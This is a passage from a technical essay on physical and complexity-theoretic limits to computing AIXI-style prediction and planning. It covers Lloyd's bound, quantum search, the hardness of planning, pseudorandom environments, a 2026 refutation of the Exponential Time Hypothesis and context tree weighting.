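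If gravity can also store information, the limit on memory rises to about 10^120 bits. This follows from the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region to an amount proportional to its surface area in units of the Planck length squared. Lloyd cautions in the longer preprint of his article that a precise account has to wait for a quantum theory of gravity.

### Why other authors quote 10^122

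The age of the universe is 8 × 10^60 Planck times, and its square is 6.5 × 10^121, which is closer to 10^122 than to 10^120. The two versions of Lloyd's formula differ by a factor of about 80 because 1/(Gt²) is about 80 times the density he used in the first. He considers such discrepancies within his margin of error, and notes that keeping all the numerical factors gives about 10^123. His later article, *A theory of quantum gravity based on quantum computation*, uses 10^122.

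Recent figures still vary. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) repeats 10^120, and *The Observer World* (2026) gives 10^121 operations and 10^122 bits. *A Heuristic Study of Temperature* (2025) uses recent measurements of the universe's expansion to add up the energy within a slightly different boundary over the universe's history, and arrives at 1.27 × 10^122 operations. However, it multiplies the energy by 2π/ħ instead of the Margolus–Levitin factor, 2/(πħ), which is about ten times smaller and would give 1.3 × 10^121.

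The disagreement between 10^120 and 10^123 hardly matters for an exponential search, because a thousand times more computation extends the search only to programs about ten bits longer.

### What the bound takes for granted

Lloyd's number is an upper limit on how many operations matter could have performed, whether or not the universe is a computer. It is also the minimum number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. An agent that tested a program simulating every particle from the Big Bang onward would therefore use all of those operations on a single candidate.

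Sivanandam (2010), in *A Computational Anthropic Principle*, points out that Lloyd treats the universe as dominated by matter, whereas dark energy now dominates it. Correcting this changes the past total little. The earliest periods also add little. Lloyd estimates that inflation, the burst of very rapid expansion at the beginning, allowed at most 10^32 operations within the horizon. Including the energy of the gravitational field, if anyone could compute with it, would only double the total.

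A more serious objection is that energy alone does not limit computing speed. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes quantum systems whose speed relative to their energy grows without bound as the computation gets longer. He concludes that a limit also requires assumptions about how densely a computer can store information and how fast it can transmit it. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats this warning. *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (2008) questions whether a theorem about simple quantum systems applies to an expanding universe, and proposes relativistic versions.

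Without the theorem, one could assume that each of the 10^90 bits has changed once every Planck time since the Big Bang. That would make about 10^151 changes, or 2^501. Nobody knows how to make anything change that fast, but even this assumption adds only about 100 bits to the longest programs that a brute-force search could cover.

Other choices about what to count can raise or lower the figure. *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation* (2026) obtains more operations than an earlier estimate, and attributes the difference to counting classical operations instead of quantum ones. Sivanandam's own correction lowers the figure. Erasing a bit always produces some entropy, and the visible universe can hold only a limited amount, so a computer that erases its old results could use each bit about twice before it reached the limit. With the 10^90 bits that matter can register, this would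 leave roughly 10^90 erasures. A computer can avoid producing this entropy by making every step reversible, but it then has to undo its work instead of wiping its memory.

### Limits on future computing

Lloyd's total covers only the past. The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits future computation, because galaxies beyond a distance of c/H, where H is the rate of expansion, recede too fast for any signal from us to reach them. If the expansion kept slowing instead, a civilisation could exceed Lloyd's total by waiting.

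Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, work out how much energy such a civilisation could gather. The civilisation sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light, which turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Radiation from beyond half the horizon distance would never arrive, so only an eighth of the volume is useful. The expansion of the universe stretches the radiation on its way back, so it keeps an eighth of its energy on average. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Correcting for the matter that still slows the expansion would roughly double this figure.

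An accelerating universe also has a lowest temperature, because its horizon gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. Processing one bit against this background noise takes at least 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. Dividing the uncorrected energy by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the whole future. If the machines instead computed where they found the matter and sent home only the results, the total would be about six times smaller, because each machine would have limited time before it lost contact.

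Krauss and Starkman infer that Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every 18 months, cannot continue for more than 600 years. The number 10^120 is about 2^399, and 399 doublings take about 600 years.

The physicist Raphael Bousso derived a limit on information instead of operations. As Aaronson and Ambainis explain in *Quantum Search of Spatial Regions*, any one experiment can access at most 3π/(Λ ln 2) bits, where Λ is the cosmological constant, which sets how strongly the universe's expansion accelerates. With the measured value of Λ, the limit is about 10^122 bits. Even in an infinite universe, most of the matter recedes too quickly for anyone to use it as memory.

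Bousso's 10^122 matches Lloyd's limit, the square of the universe's age in Planck times, by a coincidence of our era, because matter and dark energy now contribute comparable shares of the universe's energy. Lloyd's limit grows with the universe's age, so it was the tighter of the two earlier, and Bousso's will be later. In *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound*, Davies also gets 10^122 bits both from the region we could have seen so far and from the region we can ever interact with.

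| Bound | What it counts | Value | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | bits processed by an Earth-sized computer over the Earth's age | 10^93 | computers read bits as energy levels |
| Lloyd | operations since the Big Bang | 10^120 to 10^123 | energy limits speed |
| Lloyd | bits registered now | 10^90, or 10^120 with gravity | all matter converted to radiation |
| Krauss and Starkman | bits processed in the whole future | 1.35 × 10^120 | constant dark energy, and every bit costs energy |
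| Bousso | bits accessible to one experiment | 10^122 | a positive cosmological constant |

### What fits into 10^120 operations

The next table compares the computing requirements derived in the three preceding sections with Lloyd's lower figure. For each method, it gives the largest size at which a single use stays within that figure. Every program step counts as one operation.

| Task | Operations | Largest size |
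|---|---|---|
| Run every program of length l for one step | 2^l | l = 398 bits |
| Run every program of length l for 10^9 steps | 2^l × 10^9 | l = 368 bits |
| Check every string of l_P bits in AIXItl's setup | l_P^2 × 2^l_P | l_P = 381 bits |
| List every policy, A = E = 2 | 2^(2^h − 1) | h = 8 cycles |
| Search the tree of futures, A = E = 2 | 4^h | h = 199 cycles |
| Search the tree of futures, A = 10, E = 256 | 2,560^h | h = 35 cycles |
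| Plan with the mixture, A = E = 2, l = 200, t = 10^6 | 4^h × 2^200 × 10^6 | h = 89 cycles |

Testing every 5,376-bit string, the length of Horne's chess program, just once would exceed the visible universe's computation budget by a factor of about 10^1,498. For AIXItl to stay within that budget, the proof it requires for a policy would have to fit into 48 characters.

Planning is even more limited when the percepts are images. A black and white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400 possible values, or about 2.6 × 10^120. Even an agent that knew exactly which program produced its percepts, had two actions and looked one cycle ahead would have to visit more leaves than the visible universe has performed operations. A real camera produces far more than 400 bits per image. With the 2^65,536 action-percept pairs that Hutter suggests for a human-like agent, the number of leaves would exceed the number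 of operations by a factor of more than 10^19,000.

Shannon's estimate of 10^120 chess games happens to equal Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the visible universe could have performed. If examining a game took one operation, that would be just about enough to examine them all. The agent that has to discover the rules faces about 10^308 futures over the same 40 cycles.

These sizes are generous because they allow the agent the whole history of the visible universe for one action and leave out the billions of years that light would need to bring the results together. An actual computer also needs many elementary operations for each step. Lloyd allows 10^5 per clock cycle when he estimates the work done by existing computers, and at that rate the longest programs in the first row would have 382 bits instead of 398.

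### How little a larger budget helps

Errors in the budget matter little because program length and horizon grow only with the logarithm of the budget. Multiplying the number of operations by 10^10 adds 33 bits to l, or about 17 cycles to the horizon of the binary tree. With 10 actions and 256 percepts, it adds three cycles. The table shows the effect over a much wider range.

| Budget | Operations | Longest programs | Binary tree |
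|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion steps per second, for one second | 10^12 | 39 bits | 19 cycles |
| One kilogram at the Margolus–Levitin limit, for one second | 5 × 10^50 | 168 bits | 84 cycles |
| Bremermann's Earth-sized computer | 10^93 | 308 bits | 154 cycles |
| The visible universe, lower figure | 10^120 | 398 bits | 199 cycles |
| The visible universe, higher figure | 10^123 | 408 bits | 204 cycles |
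| 10^10 visible universes | 10^130 | 431 bits | 215 cycles |

From the first row to the fourth, the budget grows by a factor of 10^108, while the limit on program length grows about tenfold. Davies counts about 10^80 particles of matter in the visible universe. If each of them could do as much computing as the entire universe has done, the limit would rise to 664 bits, or 83 characters of text. Krauss and Starkman's allowance for the future would roughly double Lloyd's total for the past, which would add one bit to the limit.

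All the figures in these tables assume brute force. Physical limits don't determine whether a better algorithm could avoid the exponential growth in computation.

### Can the whole universe search 500 bits?

In *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (2014), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro applies the same numbers to security. He takes 10^122 operations, about 2^406, and concludes that the entire universe, used as a quantum computer, could not search all combinations of 500 bits. He considers this good news because it would let people build infrastructure today that still constrains future superintelligences. A lock with a 500-bit key would withstand any of them, provided that trying every key is the only way to open it.

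He is right about classical search. There are 2^500 keys, or 3.3 × 10^150, and 10^122 operations could test only about one in 3 × 10^28 of them. Even the very generous limit of 10^151 changes would allow only two or three per key.

But Omohundro writes of a quantum computer, which does not have to test the keys one at a time. In 1996 Lov Grover discovered how such a computer can find one marked item among N in about √N steps. The computer begins in a combination of all N keys, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. The probability of observing a key is the square of its amplitude. Each step checks the whole combination at once and shifts about 2/√N of amplitude to the right key. After roughly 0.8 × √N steps, the right key has nearly all of the amplitude, and a measurement reveals it.

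A quantum search through the N = 2^500 possibilities for 500 bits takes about √N steps, which is 2^250, or 1.8 × 10^75, far below 10^120. If only the total number of operations mattered, the limit would double from 398 bits to 797. No quantum algorithm can do much better in general, because an unstructured search takes at least on the order of √N steps. Problems with more structure can be far easier. Lloyd estimates that 10^120 operations would be enough to factor a number of 10^60 bits with Peter Shor's quantum algorithm.

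Time is a further limit, because each of Grover's steps acts on the result of the previous one, so a single computer has to perform them in sequence. Even at one step per Planck time, 1.8 × 10^75 steps would take about 3 × 10^24 years. Many quantum computers could each search a share of the keys, but this is inefficient. With four computers, each has a quarter of the keys and needs half as many steps, so the search takes half as long but uses twice as many operations in total.

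Suppose each computer can perform T steps in the available time, and all of them together can perform B steps. Then there can be B/T computers. Each can search T² keys, so together they can search B × T keys. The next table applies this with B = 10^120, counting each key test as one step.

| Shortest time per step | Steps in sequence since the Big Bang | Longest key |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 10^120 | about 797 bits |
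| Planck time | 8 × 10^60 | about 600 bits |
| 10^-20 seconds (Bledsoe's limit) | 4 × 10^37 | about 520 bits |
| one nanosecond | 4 × 10^26 | about 467 bits |

In the last row, memory runs out before operations do. If each computer needs at least 500 bits, the 10^90 bits in matter are enough for only 2 × 10^87 computers.

Whether Omohundro's claim holds therefore depends on how fast a quantum computer can take one step after another, although he presents it as a consequence of the number of operations. At Bledsoe's limit, a 500-bit key would be just within reach if testing a key took one operation. If each test took a million operations in sequence, the longest key within reach would have about 484 bits, and the claim would hold. It certainly holds for any machine that resembles existing ones, and such a machine would also have to protect its quantum state from disturbance for billions of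 years. A designer who wants a margin against every case in the table can use a 1,000-bit key.

Aaronson and Ambainis study a related limit on searching data spread out in space. A classical search can cover only about 10^61 bits, because most of a larger store would recede beyond the cosmological horizon before the search finished. They show that a quantum search could in principle cover a flat region of close to 10^122 bits in about the same time, though they do not know how anyone could prepare such a large store. This limit doesn't apply to a search through keys or programs, because a computer can generate them as needed.

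### Quantum algorithms for universal prediction

Grover's method can search for one program that reproduces the data, and for that search the table for keys also applies to program lengths. But Solomonoff induction requires the combined weight of all such programs, so the computer has to count them. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines how much a quantum computer could speed up this counting.

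A simplified speed prior considers only programs of the same length as the data, n bits. Computing it takes n² phases, with a longer running time allowed in each. In each phase, a classical computer checks all 2^n programs and counts those that print the data. Replacing this loop with a quantum counting algorithm, which combines Grover's search with a method for measuring how fast the amplitudes rotate, reduces the total time from the order of n^4 × 2^n to n^4 × 2^(n/2).

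The factor n^4 is too optimistic because it allows only about i steps for running a program in phase i, while the definition it is derived from allows 2^(i−n) steps, an astronomical number in the last phases. The saving on the number of programs does not depend on this. It halves the exponent, as in the search for a key, so the time remains exponential and the longest feasible programs become at most about twice as long.

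Catt and Hutter also try to avoid exponential running time by running all the programs in superposition on a quantum computer and estimating from repeated measurements what fraction of them print the data. The time needed to keep the error within ε grows as 1/ε². If only one program in 2^n prints the data, ε has to be about 2^-n, and the method needs about 2^(2n) measurements, which is more than the number of runs a classical computer needs to try every program.

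Catt and Hutter doubt that any quantum algorithm can do much better. Their problem belongs to #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions that are each easy to check, and they conjecture that it is among the hardest in that class. If it is, a fast quantum algorithm for it would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse, meaning that a series of ever harder types of problem would turn out to be equally hard. Most complexity theorists do not expect such a collapse, but the argument rests on a conjecture that Catt and Hutter could not prove.

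Catt and Hutter's last proposal gives each program the past data y as input and counts the programs that go on to print the continuation x. The programs no longer have to print y before x, so the fraction that succeed should usually be larger, and a few measurements might be enough. They conjecture, again without proof, that the resulting predictions are close to those of the speed prior.

An agent called AIXIq uses these predictions in AIXI's equation. Its planning still visits every future, so the factor (A·E)^h remains. The predictions also have to be accurate enough that their errors do not add up over the tree, and the accuracy Catt and Hutter choose introduces a factor of 2^(2·A·E·h). With two actions and two percepts, the two factors multiply to 2^(10h), and 10^120 operations allow at most 39 cycles. With 10 actions and 256 percepts, the second factor is 2^5,120 for a single cycle.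 A less cautious choice of accuracy might reduce the second factor considerably, but even if the predictions required no computation, the tree would still limit the agent to 35 cycles.

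## Whether a better algorithm could avoid the exponential cost

The number of programs and futures determines how much computation it takes to examine them all, but many problems with exponentially many candidates have algorithms that examine very few of them.

A better algorithm can be much faster and still take exponential time, as in the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of towns. Checking every route through 30 towns at a trillion per second takes 140 billion years. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method that records, for every set of towns and each possible final town in it, the shortest way to visit the set and end at that town. It builds the larger sets from the smaller ones, without listing complete routes. For 30 towns it takes about 10^11 steps, or a tenth of a second on the same computer.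 Its running time is still exponential, and 100 towns would take 50 trillion years.

A better algorithm can sometimes avoid exponential running time completely. Suppose each new bit of a sequence depends on a fixed selection of the previous 400 bits. It is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 2^400 possible selections, about the number of operations the visible universe could have performed. But after 800 bits, each of the last 400 gives one linear equation for the unknown selection. Solving these equations takes about 400^3 steps, or 64 million, and any solution predicts the rest of the sequence correctly.

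A proof that AIXI's task is hard therefore has to cover every possible algorithm for the task, so counting programs or futures is not enough.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by the resources that the best algorithm needs as the input grows. The class P contains the questions that some program answers in polynomial time. The model of computer hardly matters, because ordinary computers can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown. Aaronson (2004) points out in *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* that either quantum computers are an exception to this rule, or quantum mechanics needs modifying, or ordinary computers can factor large numbers quickly.

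NP contains the questions for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One of them is whether any program of at most l bits prints the given data within t steps, as long as t is at most polynomial in the amount of data, because one can check a proposed program by running it and looking at its output. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Tens of thousands of NP-complete questions are known, including the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem ("is there a route shorter than 1,000 kilometres?").

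PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a program can try candidates one at a time, reusing the same memory. Expectimax also needs only polynomial memory, because it can follow one future at a time. Most researchers believe that P, NP and PSPACE are all different, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

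### How hard planning is

In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis determined the computational complexity of several planning problems. If the agent knows the rules of its environment and can see which state it is in, it can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. If part of the state is hidden and the horizon is no longer than the number of states, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply that P equals PSPACE.

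The proof turns logical formulas into environments. For the formula (x or y) and (not x or not y), the environment secretly picks one of the two clauses in brackets, tosses a coin to set y, and shows the agent the result. The agent then sets x and receives a reward of 1 if the secret clause is true. It can always get the reward by setting x to the opposite of y, which makes both clauses true. If it had to set x before seeing y, it would get only 3/4 on average. In general, the agent can be certain of the reward exactly when it can make the whole formula true however the coins land, and deciding whether it can is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

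With 400 clauses, 50 values set by coin tosses and 50 set by the agent, the tree has 4^50, or about 10^30, leaves. The task would be easy for an agent that knew the secret clause, because it would only need to track whether that clause was already true. The task is hard because the agent doesn't know which of 400 very simple environments it is in. AIXI plans under the same kind of uncertainty, with far more environments.

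Without a limit on the horizon, the problem becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can determine, for every environment with finitely many known states, whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. Giving later rewards less weight makes approximation possible again. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each cycle counts 90% as much as the one before, all rewards after the first 66 cycles are worth less than 0.01 in total, so the agent can ignore them.

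For some games, we can prove that perfect play takes exponential time without relying on any unproved assumption. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this in 1981 for a version of chess on an n-by-n board, where the time grows exponentially in n. Their theorem rules out a fast method that works for all board sizes, but it doesn't determine how long perfect play takes on the ordinary 8-by-8 board.

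All these results concern the worst case. Every algorithm is slow on some inputs (for the PSPACE-complete problem, if P and PSPACE differ), but those inputs may be rare or artificial. In 2006, researchers found a route through 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and proved that it was the shortest. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that P ≠ NP could coexist with programs that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". An agent might still plan well in an environment with enough structure, but AIXI's definition requires the best action in every environment.

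### An environment that prints pseudorandom bits

Cryptography provides stronger evidence about induction because it requires problems that are hard on almost every input, not just the worst ones. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random seed into a long string of bits. It is secure if no fast program can distinguish its output from coin tosses noticeably better than guessing.

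An environment could run such a generator on a secret 128-bit seed and print one bit per cycle. The agent guesses each bit in advance and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess. If the generator's code takes 2,000 bits (an invented figure), the code and seed together make a program of 2,128 bits. The bound on mistakes derived earlier then limits Solomonoff's predictor to at most 2,128 wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. Over a million cycles, it is right at least about 99.8% of the time, so AIXI would collect almost all the available reward.

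If the generator is secure, no fast agent can correctly guess at least 997,872 of a million output bits. Someone could use such an agent to tell the generator's output from coin tosses, which the generator's security rules out. They would have the agent guess a million bits of unknown origin one by one, then count the correct guesses. Coin tosses would give about 500,000, give or take 500, far fewer than the generator's output. Even an agent that was right only 50.3% of the time on the generator's output would be enough, because 503,000 correct guesses is six standard deviations above the average for coin tosses. So every fast agent earns about half of what AIXI earns.

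Trying every 128-bit seed would work, but there are 3.4 × 10^38 of them, and at a trillion per second that would take about 10^19 years. The number of seeds is still far below the physical limit of 10^120 operations. Trying every 400-bit seed would exceed that limit, and using a seed of that length makes the environment's program only 272 bits longer.

Being able to experiment would not help either. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 paper on learning theory, sets out the chain of results behind this kind of argument, starting from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on a random input. Multiplying two large primes, as in RSA, is a candidate. If any one-way function exists, so do secure generators, which can be used to build pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function maps each input to a bit that looks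 like a coin toss but is always the same for that input. An agent in an environment built on such a function can choose its inputs freely and still cannot predict the output for a new one.

Such environments can look simple. The same paper proves that a single artificial neuron, fed its own outputs step by step, can simulate any polynomial-time computation with only polynomial overhead. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all such neurons from their inputs and final outputs alone.

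The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, an agent could find the seed by asking "is there a seed beginning with 0 that prints these bits?", then asking the same about the second bit, and so on, for 128 questions. The argument also doesn't show that weather, language or animal behaviour is as hard to predict as encrypted data. Encrypted data occur in the real world, but an agent can often do well without predicting them.

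### Prediction in a world without one-way functions

Conversely, if one-way functions do not exist, fast universal prediction is possible on average. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin announced this in 1990 without publishing the details. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) works out the details and connects the result to other kinds of learning.

Prediction can be treated as inverting a function. The function takes t random bits, runs a universal machine on them for t steps, and returns whatever the machine has printed. It is easy to compute, and inverting it on some data x means finding a program that prints x. If one-way functions don't exist, a fast algorithm can do this for most of the outputs that random inputs produce. A stronger version samples almost uniformly from all the inputs that produce x. A program of l bits begins a fraction 2^-l of all inputs, so this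 version returns programs that print x roughly in proportion to their weights 2^-l.

The predictor then runs the program it has found past the end of the data. If 82 out of 100 programs found in this way continue with a 1, the probability of a 1 is about 82%. The predictor has estimated the ratio of two sums over programs without computing either sum. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the theorem that this procedure, called universal extrapolation, is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

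*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) describes a learner for environments with a hidden state of s bits that changes after every observation. An efficient random process must choose the initial state, and an efficient program must produce the observations, but the learner knows neither. It needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations to predict the next one to within ε, except with probability δ. For a 1,000-bit state and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about a million observations, ignoring a constant factor. The best earlier method, from 2006, needed on the order of a billion and had to know the process in advance.

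The method's running time grows exponentially with the data's computational depth. Data are deep if they have a short explanation but every explanation that runs within the time limit is much longer or much rarer. An efficient process almost never produces deep data, because each additional bit of depth halves the bound on the probability. The method is therefore fast on typical data but can be very slow on deep data.

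The theorem requires that no one-way functions exist. Even one, however contrived, makes universal prediction infeasible. The theorem does not require NP to be easy. Impagliazzo used the name "Pessiland" for a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist, so people have neither fast algorithms for those problems nor secure codes. Hirahara and Nanashima call Pessiland "a wonderland for machine learning", and nobody has ruled out that we live in it.

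Hirahara and Nanashima's later article, *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025), removes the restriction on how the hidden program is chosen. It assumes that a fast algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time. It then constructs a predictor that works for every s-bit program that runs for at most t steps. The predictor runs in time polynomial in t, and s doesn't appear as an exponent, so under this assumption prediction can avoid the factor 2^l.

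They also describe a predictor that needs no unproved assumption. If some polynomial-time algorithm predicts a source of bits well, so does theirs. Like Hutter's algorithm M, it is optimal only asymptotically, and they concede that it may be too slow in practice. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, it also cannot predict the pseudorandom environment well, because no fast algorithm can.

Quantum computers would not necessarily change this. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that no fast quantum algorithm can predict quantum data universally if one-way puzzles exist. One-way puzzles are a quantum counterpart of one-way functions. A fast quantum algorithm can generate a puzzle together with its solution, but cannot find a solution from the puzzle alone.

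### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a prominent conjecture about the hardness of 3-SAT, turned out to be false in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each containing at most three variables or their negations. With n variables there are 2^n choices. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

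On 26 October OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out polynomial factors, it is

```
2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))
```

The fraction tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and Anthropic has formalised the result in the proof checker Lean. Simpler proofs followed within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another in November.

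Not all experts had believed the hypothesis. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi says his first reaction was surprise, while Ryan Williams of MIT, a long-standing sceptic, says he felt vindicated. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard. Those arguments have lost their support, but their conclusions may still be true.

The improvement also appears only on extremely large formulas. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into K tables, each pair of which shares a block of bits, and combines the tables in several levels. Each level squares K but reduces the exponent by only a constant factor, so a large saving requires an astronomically large K. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates how large a formula must be for the algorithm to overtake the best older ones.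 Even after his improvements, the formula needs about 2^420 clauses if it has as many clauses as variables, and an estimated 2^8,600,000,000 variables in general. The visible universe could not store a formula with 2^420 clauses. He also proves that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's can achieve a gain on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables.

### Why this does not reduce the search for programs

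Even a practical version of the new algorithm would not reduce the factor 2^l. Using it requires translating "some l-bit program prints these data within t steps" into a 3-SAT formula. The formula needs variables for the l unknown bits of the program and for what the machine does at each step, plus clauses that make each step follow from the one before. It therefore has about t or more variables, whereas brute force searches over only the l bits and calculates everything else.

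Suppose l = 400 and t = 1,000,000. Brute force takes about 2^420 steps. With one variable per step of the machine, the fraction in the new bound is about 0.97, so the new algorithm takes about 2^970,000 steps, even if the constant hidden in the O() is 1. A program that prints n bits runs for at least about n steps, so the translation could help only when the program is almost as long as the data and therefore compresses them very little.

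Fortnow gives a general form of this limitation. A task that consists of guessing some bits and checking them within T steps now has an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than T. That exponent depends on T, however few bits there are to guess. The travelling salesman problem gains nothing for the same reason, and its best algorithm still takes roughly 2^n steps. Even a small increase in the number of variables can cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. The natural translation uses about n log n variables for a network of n points, so the new bound is no longer subexponential in n.

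An older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, has not been refuted. It rules out running times of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old results still follow from it, with slightly weaker exponents. The paper also notes that a separate hypothesis, about formulas with clauses of any length, is still open. It holds that no algorithm can reduce the factor 2^n to 2^(cn) for any fixed c below 1. An algorithm that always took only about 2^(0.99l) steps to find l bits that pass a fast test would refute it.

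A better algorithm could matter for AIXI without running in polynomial time. The next table compares different running times for finding a program as long as Horne's 5,376-bit chess program, excluding the time to run each candidate.

| Running time | Steps for l = 5,376 | Within 10^120 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| 2^l | 2^5,376 | no |
| 2^(l^0.9) | about 2^2,277 | no |
| 2^(l^0.69) | about 2^375 | yes |
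| 2^√l | about 2^73 | yes, about 300 years at a trillion steps per second |

No known algorithm avoids the exponential cost for arbitrary programs. The existence of secure pseudorandom generators would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, but would not by itself rule out one with a running time like 2^√l. Ruling that out would require the stronger assumption that breaking some generator takes nearly as long as trying every seed.

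### What an answer to P versus NP would settle

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a human or a machine to prove it in his lifetime, because a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, and there are infinitely many of them. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. Given what happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that is a reasonable objection to confident forecasts, but it isn't evidence for or against P ≠ NP.

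Hirahara and Nanashima note that if P = NP, a time-bounded form of Solomonoff induction would be easy to implement. "Easy" means that it runs in polynomial time, and Fortnow warns that the algorithm could still be too slow to ever use. Planning might remain hard even if P = NP, because PSPACE could still be larger than NP.

If P ≠ NP, planning with hidden state has no polynomial-time algorithm that works in every case. Prediction could still be easy on average. Nobody knows whether finding the shortest fast program for given data is NP-complete, so it might be easier than the hardest problems in NP. The average case depends on whether one-way functions exist. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that they exist if and only if the length of the shortest fast program is hard to compute for a noticeable fraction of random strings.

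## What practical approximations give up

Choosing a single action by brute force takes on the order of (A·E)^h × 2^l × t steps. Systems that run on real computers avoid this by solving an easier problem than AIXI's. They consider only environments with a convenient structure, sample a few futures instead of searching all of them, or train a predictor in advance so that each later decision is fast.

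### Fewer environments

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known working agent of this kind. Its equation has the same form as AIXI's, but it considers only prediction suffix trees instead of all programs. Such a tree predicts the next bit from the last few, up to a maximum of D. For example, it might give a 1 a probability of 0.9 if the last bit was 0, and either 0.2 or 0.6 if the last bit was 1, depending on the bit before that.

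There are 2 possible shapes for a tree of depth at most 1, 5 for depth at most 2, 26 for depth at most 3 and 677 for depth at most 4. Each number is the square of the one before, plus one, because a tree is either a single node or splits into two subtrees. In most of the experiments the maximum depth D was 96, which gives a number of shapes with about 10^28 digits.

Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the weighted sum over all these trees exactly. It keeps one node for each context, meaning each possible run of up to D recent bits, and counts the 0s and 1s that have followed. If a context has led to a zeros and b ones, a simple estimator gives the next 1 a probability of (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). Let KT be the probability that this estimator would have given to all the bits seen in that context. Each node above the maximum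 depth then gets the value

```
P(node) = ½ × KT(node) + ½ × P(child 0) × P(child 1)
```

and a node at depth D gets KT alone. The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that split. A tree that splits treats the data in its two branches separately, so multiplying the two children's totals accounts for every combination of a left subtree with a right subtree.

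Suppose D is 1 and the data are a 0 followed by 10101010. Without a split, the counts are four 0s and four 1s, and their KT probability is 0.0011. With a split, a 1 follows every 0 and a 0 follows every 1, so the KT probability is 0.27 in each branch and the product is 0.075. The tree that splits therefore has 98.6% of the weight, and the mixture gives the next bit an 89% probability of being 1.

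A new bit affects only the D + 1 nodes that match its context, so with D = 96 an update recalculates 97 nodes, however long the history is. The agent uses a separate tree for each bit of the percept, and it treats its own actions as context without predicting them. The number of steps is therefore proportional to D times the number of bits in a percept, which replaces the factor 2^l × t.

The mixture also learns quickly if the environment is a suffix tree with fixed probabilities. For a tree with S leaves, the excess loss over n bits is at most S × (½ log₂(n/S) + 1), plus the number of bits needed to describe the tree's shape. With ten leaves and a million bits, the bound is about 112 bits. Solomonoff's predictor has a similar guarantee for every computable environment, but context tree weighting has none for environments outside its class.

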